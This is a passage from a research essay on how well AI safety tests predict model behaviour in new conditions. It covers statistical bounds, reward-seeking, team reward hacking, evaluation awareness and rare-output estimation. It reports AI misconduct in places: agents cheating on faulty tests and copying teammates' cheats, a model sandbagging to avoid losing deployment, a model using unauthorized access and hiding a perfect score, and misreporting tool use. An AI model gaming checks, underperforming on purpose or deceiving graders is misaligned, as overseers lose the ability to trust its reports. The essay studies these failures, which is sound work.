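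If the testers know about the condition, they can test it directly, which takes far fewer tests. After 300 tests in that condition without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. If the condition makes up 1% of use, it then adds at most about 0.01% to the overall failure rate. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes the general method of dividing the possible inputs into groups and combining each group's failure rate with its frequency in use. This method does not solve the problem for conditions that nobody thought to treat as a separate group.

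When a condition occurs in use but never in testing, no finite *K* covers it. We can still set such conditions aside and assume the worst about them. If they make up a share *d* of real use, then

failure rate in use ≤ *K* × failure rate in testing + *d*

With 10,000 clean tests, *K* = 10 for everything else and *d* = 0.1%, the limit is 0.4%. More tests of the same kind would bring the limit closer to 0.1%, but never below it.

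No cleverer analysis of the same results removes the problem. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares two models that differ only in a condition that is rare in testing, where one is safe and the other fails. Write *t* for the condition's share of the tests and *u* for its share of use. If the second model always fails there, any method of estimating the failure rate in use from *m* random tests has an average error of at least

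(*u*/4)(1 − *t*)^*m*

for at least one of the two models. In the example above, that is about 0.23 percentage points.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each question in light of the earlier answers. Choosing questions this way doesn't help them find failures scattered at random among the possible inputs. But such failures are on average as rare in use as in testing, so the worrying failures are those tied to something that differs systematically between the two. Standard assumptions in cryptography also imply that someone could hide a failure so well that no feasible number of queries would find it.

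How often a condition occurs in use depends on who the users are. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow. Snow may be uncommon for drivers overall, but someone in a snowy region may drive in it on nearly every trip, so the average failure rate is a poor estimate of that person's risk. Users of a language model can also change these frequencies on purpose. Once someone publishes a prompt that makes the model misbehave, others can copy it, so a condition may become common because the model fails in it.

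The formula also assumes that the model fails equally often in a given condition whether or not it is being tested, which may be false if the model can recognize tests. When testing for the gravest failures, testers can't responsibly create situations in which an AI could actually succeed at going rogue, which *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls "dangerous inputs." A simulation can substitute for these situations only if the model behaves the same way in it.

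### What training has produced

The negative results above allow for every possible system. The same reasoning would count against any general claim in arithmetic. The statement "every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes, and no larger one is" fits all the direct checks of Goldbach's conjecture as well as the conjecture does. This doesn't trouble mathematicians, because what they know about primes counts against a sudden change at that point. Similarly, developers produce a model through training, which has regularities, rather than picking one at random from all the systems that could pass their tests. If training rarely produced models that are safe only in tests, a clean record would deserve much more weight than the worst case suggests.

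But training also has regularities that lead to failure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known examples. In one, a program for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. In the other, an agent was trained by *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. As long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, no score can distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that runs right.

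*Underspecification* is a broader term, meaning that the training data and the usual tests don't determine which of several models a developer will get. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google made the term popular in 2020. They found that models trained in the same way from different random starting points could score equally well on standard tests but differ on stress tests.

Random variation in training can have large effects on language models too. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order and letting it set its own rewards. Half the runs used one way of asking the model for its rating, and half used another. The untrained model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and denied having feelings. After training, some versions claimed to have feelings, and one identified itself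 as the Guardian Angel of China. The reward specified almost nothing, so little kept the 60 versions alike. This toy project is only weak evidence about commercial models, because their developers choose the rewards and test for the results they want.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether goals in new conditions follow a pattern. They trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze, then trained some of them again with a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, which could have colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

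An agent that always goes to a red cross in a maze might be seeking crosses, red things or only red crosses, and its training record fits all three descriptions. This is a version of Goodman's riddle, but here an experiment can test which description is right. Brown and Young's agents generally chose by shape more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about the type of image-processing network they used. Their choices were also fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

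The agents also continued to value features of the object from their first stage of training, even when the object in the second stage didn't have them. If both objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about other features, so reversing the order of the stages could change what they ended up seeking. Two agents can therefore finish with the same second stage and perform equally well on it, but behave differently in other mazes because their first stages differed. An evaluator who knew only about the second stage could not anticipate this.

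Brown and Young then tried to predict the choices from the training history alone. Their method represents an agent by a few numbers for how much it values each feature. It simulates training by repeatedly adjusting those numbers to earn more reward, then uses the result to predict what the agent will choose in a new maze. The predictions were accurate, even for types of training that the researchers hadn't used to fit the method. The method does on a small scale what the theory of primes does for Goldbach's conjecture, but mazes with two objects are much simpler than the conditions in which people use language models.

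Training can also reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, one of them about models that comply with a rule only in certain contexts. The paper reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. If training enforces a rule only in some contexts, a switch like the one in the Llama experiment might therefore arise without the developer intending it.

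### Predicting what training favours

Apollo Research said in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that it now puts more effort into studying how training shapes behaviour than into testing, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

One tool for studying training comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the *Price equation*, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, also applies to language models. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let *w* be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, then

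change in the average of *s* = covariance of *w* and *s*

The *covariance* is the average of *w* × *s* minus the product of their separate averages. Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.09 and of each other answer by 0.99. The average of *w* × *s* is then 0.109, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.1, so flattery becomes 0.9 percentage points more common. This can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with flattery, as long as the answers that earned rewards happened to be flattering more often.

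Soubki and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic. They trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the models followed almost every hint in a later test where all the hints were wrong. A model that follows every hint scores 90% when 90% of the hints are right and zero when they are all wrong, so a test that resembled the training questions would not reveal the failure.

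The equation is true by definition, so its close match with the measured changes shows only that the researchers' samples were good enough to estimate its terms. To calculate *w*, they had to compare the model before and after each training step, using prompts of the kind they cared about. We can't use the equation to predict how training on one kind of prompt will change the answers to another, which is what we need to know for conditions nobody sampled.

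A theory can be more useful if it predicts which behaviours training will favour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in a trait during reinforcement learning into separate pressures that researchers can measure. It predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

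Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind could be rewarded in about ten attempts, while a general strategy of working out what the grader wants could be rewarded in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

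This complicates the usual advice to prepare for unknown conditions by adding variety. More varied tests are more likely to reveal a failure, and more varied training may remove habits that work only in one setting. But if the prediction is right, such training also favours a model that does well wherever it expects a grader to reward it, and that model could pass a wide range of tests.

Some evidence, though mixed, suggests that language models learn to seek reward. Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers, then observed whose preferences it favoured. The later versions favoured the grader more. Apollo Research reports that in another experiment, a model deliberately trained to cheat for rewards shifted its behaviour towards the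 grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find it. So more reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking, at least as this method measures it. A theory of training could justify confidence about untested conditions only if it predicted such differences between models before anyone ran the experiments.

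## How well have tests predicted what models do in new conditions?

Tests have predicted a new model's behaviour fairly well when the model was then released to similar users in a similar product. They have often predicted it badly when the model worked in a team with other models, or when its beliefs about how its work would be judged changed. The best evidence of success comes from OpenAI, which has compared test-based forecasts with its models' behaviour after release.

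### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies that show each kind is its forecast rate. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the forecast rates with the observed ones.

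The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, though they had updated the method after its release. They also worked out what the method would have forecast for earlier models, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in all. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, cover some of the same kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, barely better than chance.

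Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only that would also get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their method with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Overall, their method was no more accurate than this assumption. The table shows how often their method came closer to the real rate than each alternative did.

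| Kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 | Closer than the previous model's rate | Closer than a forecast from the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

The method helps when something has changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. But the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

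The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any remaining difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model.

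Forecasts based on much older conversations were also surprisingly accurate. Those made from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44. However, they were right about which of two models behaved better only 64% of the time.

An agent's work is harder to replay, because its next step depends on files, websites and other tools that have since changed. For Codex, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, the old code and past tool responses, another model could no longer tell simulated work from real work better than chance. But this realism may not last as models change. In the later Codex simulation of GPT-6 Astra, signs that the model suspected it was being tested were about 13 times as common as in the original traffic.

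The forecasts also predict only what the grader will flag. If the grader can't detect some form of deception, both the forecast and the later measurement will miss it, and the two can still match. As with any sample, very rare failures will usually not appear.

Replaying conversations can reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from the releases they studied, and it was fairly common, so this is one success on a rather easy case.

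### From one test to another

Most safety tests have never been checked against what models do in new conditions. Petrova and Burden leave it to future work to compare their benchmark scores with incident reports and user complaints. But their results show how well a model's behaviour in some scenarios predicts its behaviour in others. In one scenario, a user who claims experience with start-ups presses the model to withdraw a correct criticism of a business plan. Others involve attempts to manipulate the model or a threat to shut it down.

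A single underlying score accounts for 60% of the variation among the 24 models across the 37 behaviours, and the next largest factor accounts for 8%. If you know how a model did on most of the behaviours, you can therefore make a decent guess about the rest. Petrova and Burden suggest that the score might also predict untested behaviours.

One exception is self-preservation, where models with a high overall score did no better than the others, so evaluators have to test for it directly. The top model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also scored unevenly, averaging 4.88 out of 5 on safety but 4.03 on resisting attempts to break its rules. The overall score correlates closely with general ability (0.72), so it partly measures how capable a model is. The sample included only 24 models, many from the same few companies, so the pattern could change as developers train models differently.

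### Models in teams

Companies now often have many AI agents work together, while most safety tests cover one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much working together affects cheating. Vaid set agents coding tasks, each with one faulty test among those that judged their solutions. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

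OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file listing each teammate's submission from the previous round and whether it was accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nobody had planted the first cheats in these teams. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in their instructions, under which any code that passed the tests they could see would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Team size made little difference. With an empty file, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

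A single accepted cheat had a large effect on several models, as a further experiment showed.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Its behaviour when working alone was therefore a good guide to its behaviour with teammates, while Luna's was not. Not all Claude models resist this kind of pressure. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

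When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still went on to cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenter in only 11 of 84. Testers who relied on examples they wrote themselves would have seriously underestimated how often agents copy cheats.

The evidence is mixed on whether the cheating habit lasts. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater raised cheating to 30% within four rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when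 they moved on to a second problem.

These experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that a model's record when working alone can be very misleading, but they don't measure how often real teams of agents run into a faulty test and a teammate that exploits it.

Teams of AI agents can also go wrong when none of the agents cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can meet both goals on the final test, because 28 of the 100 patients have sepsis and at least 27 of them must be treated to reach 95%. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per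 discharge, that brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to balance them.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The drop was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five, so more capable models don't always make worse teams. A model's result on one team task therefore doesn't predict its result on another.

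Much of the difference came from what the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, checked less often how the whole program would treat patients, and more often ignored or explained away problems they noticed. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Behaviour returned to the single-agent range when one agent had the job and the authority to make the whole program safe and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. This suggests that the single-agent tests measured a real tendency, but one that depended on an agent regarding the outcome as its own responsibility.

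The sepsis result is less clear-cut than open cheating, because the agents were told to save money as well as lives. Still, if a hospital had chosen the model based on how a single agent balanced the two goals, the team of agents would have given it a very different program.

### Models that recognize tests

Enumerative induction assumes that the checked cases would have turned out the same if nobody had checked them. This is true of numbers, since 906,150,257 is a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture whether or not anyone examines it. The assumption can fail for a language model, because its behaviour can depend on whether it classifies its input as a test.

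Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 completed transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were usually recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question. In an equal mix of tests and real use, GPT-5.2 would have been right about 97% of the time. The bound described earlier limits how far behaviour can differ when a guesser can't tell tests from use. At this accuracy, failure rates in the two settings could differ by 94 percentage points or more, so the bound gives almost no protection.

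While it works, GPT-5.2 doesn't necessarily think about whether it is being tested. In two groups of alignment tests, it explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test 1.2% and 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% and 76% of the tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, all of these rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is one reason to trust replayed conversations more than invented scenarios.

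Anthropic's models are recognising tests more often. For the company's latest system card, reviewers examined signals inside the models for signs that a model treated a situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, highlights these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

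A simple calculation shows why both questions matter. Suppose that a model recognizes a share *a* of its tests and never fails in those, and that it fails at a rate *f* when it doesn't recognize a test. If recognition has nothing to do with how hard a test is, then

measured failure rate = (1 − *a*) × *f*

If *a* is 43%, the true rate is about 1.75 times the measured rate, an error that would be acceptable for most safety decisions. If *a* is 99%, the true rate is 100 times the measured rate, and 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 100 would, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% rather than 0.03%. The risk of a large error is greatest in tests for severe failures, because an opportunity to seize power or sabotage a company looks much more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

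### What happens when researchers reduce the awareness

Researchers can sometimes find the internal activity associated with a model recognising that it is being tested, and suppress that activity while the model works. If the model was behaving well only because it noticed the test, its behaviour should then get worse. Results so far are mixed.

Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made that model more willing to help with harmful requests but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier generation, which Anthropic called moderately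 concerning. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 says significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, but that this awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that altered an open model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing that awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation score almost unchanged, but the model had shown signs of awareness in only 0.8% of its answers to begin with, so there was little to suppress. Strengthening the awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The ordinary test results were probably sound for this model, but they might not have been for one that noticed tests more often.

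Different kinds of test awareness can also affect a model's behaviour differently. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on safety test prompts. When the model's reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. When the researchers inserted such statements into its reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions changed its behaviour in the expected direction. Awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. If researchers report only how much awareness they removed, they may have removed mostly the kind that has little effect on safety.

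Some models misbehave even when they recognize the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, when Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. Such misbehaviour is evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is much harder to interpret when the model has recognized the test.

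For that reason, one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The effects measured so far are mostly modest, which is reassuring for claims about common failures. But modest effects do little to support a claim that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, because a change far too small for these experiments to detect could make that claim false.

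### Behaviour that follows the grader

The prospect of being graded can affect a model even when it doesn't suspect a test. The experiments on o3 described earlier, in which later versions of the model favoured the grader more, included a test of whether the model keeps its word.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise it has made to its supervisor.

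They did this with an early and a late version of o3. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In 14 other coding tests, the models' choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little during training.

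A tester who saw only the 9% might think the late version is fairly honest, even though it breaks its promise 87% of the time after reading different documents. Its good behaviour depended on how it represented the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model like this produces the same results as an honest one, so this may be a real case of the indistinguishability result. The two can behave very differently when there is no grader or the grader makes mistakes.

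Højmark and colleagues used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to any released model. Their method can also be affected by the problem it measures. For example, GPT-5.5 treated one such choice between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user. But they also report similar behaviour outside these experiments. During one evaluation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

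### Which changes broke the predictions

Predictions lost fairly little accuracy when the subject matter changed. OpenAI's forecasts held up despite a change of model and months of change in what users asked, and even forecasts based on chats from the time of GPT-4 were roughly right about GPT-5.4's behaviour rates. The number of agents in a team made almost no difference when they couldn't see each other's output.

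The predictions that failed worst mostly involved a change in what the model had reason to think was allowed, was rewarded or was its own job. Adding one sentence about which code gets accepted raised cheating from about 6% to 44%, and adding an accepted example raised it to over 90% in some models. Splitting a project among nine agents changed which goal the finished program served, and documents about a grader changed whether a model kept its word. The wording about internet access that strongly affected GPT-6 Astra's hacking also fits this pattern. The calculator hacking forecast doesn't, because it failed mainly due to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

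This pattern is a useful guide to what testers should vary, but the studies are too few, and their cases too selectively chosen, to establish it. Srinivasan and colleagues chose their two programming tasks because earlier work had found that teams did worse on them. Vaid needed problems on which cheating was possible and tempting. Some of Petrova and Burden's scenarios are attacks meant to push models to their limits. These choices make sense for understanding failures, but averaging the results would not show how often a change of conditions makes a prediction fail.

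Researchers also have more reason to publish a result like 94% than a null result. For example, the finding that suppressing awareness left self-preservation unchanged appears in an appendix. Successful predictions are harder to document because only developers have the records of real use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that the records companies analyse mostly cover clicks, speed and whether customers come back, which can't confirm claims about alignment based on a benchmark.

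There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies have an interest in showing that their tests work, and OpenAI was assessing its own method on its own models. Williams and colleagues left less room for selective reporting by settling on 20 kinds of misbehaviour and reporting the result for each, including the forecast that was off by a factor of 21. For nine of the 20, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next, so surprises are probably less common than the experiments on teams and graders suggest. But ordinary chat with a slightly newer model is about the mildest change of conditions a release can bring, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would hold if models' capabilities suddenly expanded.

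## Can knowledge of a model's internals play the part that theory plays in mathematics?

Knowing how a machine works inside can turn a few tests into a guarantee about every input, though so far only for very simple machines. Take a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Someone who can only run it will never finish testing, because it might behave differently on strings longer than any they have tried. But if we open it and find that it has just two internal states, and that a fixed rule decides how each digit moves it between them, seven tests are enough: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Correct answers on these determine the whole rule, so the machine will be right on strings of any length.

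*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves a general version for systems that learn from examples. If a system responds only to the present symbol, to limited sets of states and records, and to whether two things match, then for every task, tests up to some finite size determine how it behaves on all longer inputs its memory can hold. If it also responds to something that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count, no finite size is enough, because some other system will behave identically on everything tested and differently on longer inputs.

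Language models usually receive the position of each word, and they can read dates. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This is a neural-network version of Goodman's "grue". Tests with earlier dates would never expose the behaviour, but whatever responds to the date is already in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training fixes. ARC's researchers want to analyse a model's weights and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to estimate how often it will behave in a particular way.

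### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or word fragments) and outputs whichever of 48,262 tokens it scores highest. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would output a particular unlikely token.

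To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, a given token would usually never appear, so plain sampling would estimate its probability as zero.

Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that favour the rare output and then corrects for that bias. The methods calculate which input tokens raise that output's score and make those tokens more common. If an input that produces the output is 1,000 times as common in the altered sample as normal, it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

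Another method never has to find a hit. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the activations just before the final step that turns them into scores.
2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine the first part from each input with the second part from every input, which gives *n*² artificial sets of activations.
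4. Count the share of these for which the final step would output the target token.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Step 3 relies on the presumption of independence, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose that each part is unusually large for one input in 10,000, and the rare output requires both to be large. The method estimates a probability of one in 100 million. If the same inputs make both parts large, the true probability is one in 10,000.

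Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, which the researchers represented by the best possible constant guess. Importance sampling did better than recombining activations. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely beat the constant. However, the researchers scored the methods after an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out, nobody would have for a real rare failure.

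Wu and Hilton remain interested in recombination because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code isn't feasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

*Estimating Rare Events* adds a method that reaches the rare output in stages, like the sampling techniques described earlier, but moves through possible activations instead of possible inputs. On models of the same three sizes, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination for one and four layers and nearly tied for two. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

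All this work concerns single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently. A dangerous action by an AI agent would take a long series of tokens, in response to inputs with far more structure.

If such methods did work on large models, they could help with conditions that nobody sampled. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. The bound from the discussion of mismatched tests then applies. If no input is more than a billion times as common in use as in the wide range, and the failure rate over the wide range is 10^−18, the rate in use is at most one in a billion. Sampling could never establish a rate that low over the wide range, so the estimate would have to come from understanding the model.

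### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how such a small number could arise. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure makes the conditions independent, the probability of meeting all three is 10^−18, and someone who knows this can estimate it from about three million samples. Without that knowledge, the estimate would take around 10^18 samples.

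ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is deduced from a network's structure. Suppose a function takes strings of 20 binary digits, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should give 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, because it has found no reason why those 100 results bear on the others. This is close to Baker's 2007 position that checked cases carry no weight on their own. ARC doesn't deny that random samples are representative, but it wants the estimator to find the reason for a pattern, because the reason can also show when the pattern will stop.

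ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor larger than the network, that allows a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing power. The principle is not fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods for several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how much of a sphere lies on the right side of many randomly chosen planes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances, correlations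 and some more complicated statistics of the first layer's activations. It uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and continues through the layers until it has the average output, without running the network on any input.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, this method needs less computation than sampling on sufficiently wide networks, by a factor equal to the width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

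The advantage was greatest for rare events. With the computing power that 5,695 sampling runs would need, the typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Such an event has only about a 1% chance of occurring at all in that many runs.

But networks with random weights haven't learned anything. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order relationships among activations important, and the current method leaves those out. Cramér's model of the primes had a similar weakness, since it worked until structure it ignored began to matter.

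Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's internals how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems far more capable than people make its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is feasible below 50%.

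### Does every striking regularity have an explanation?

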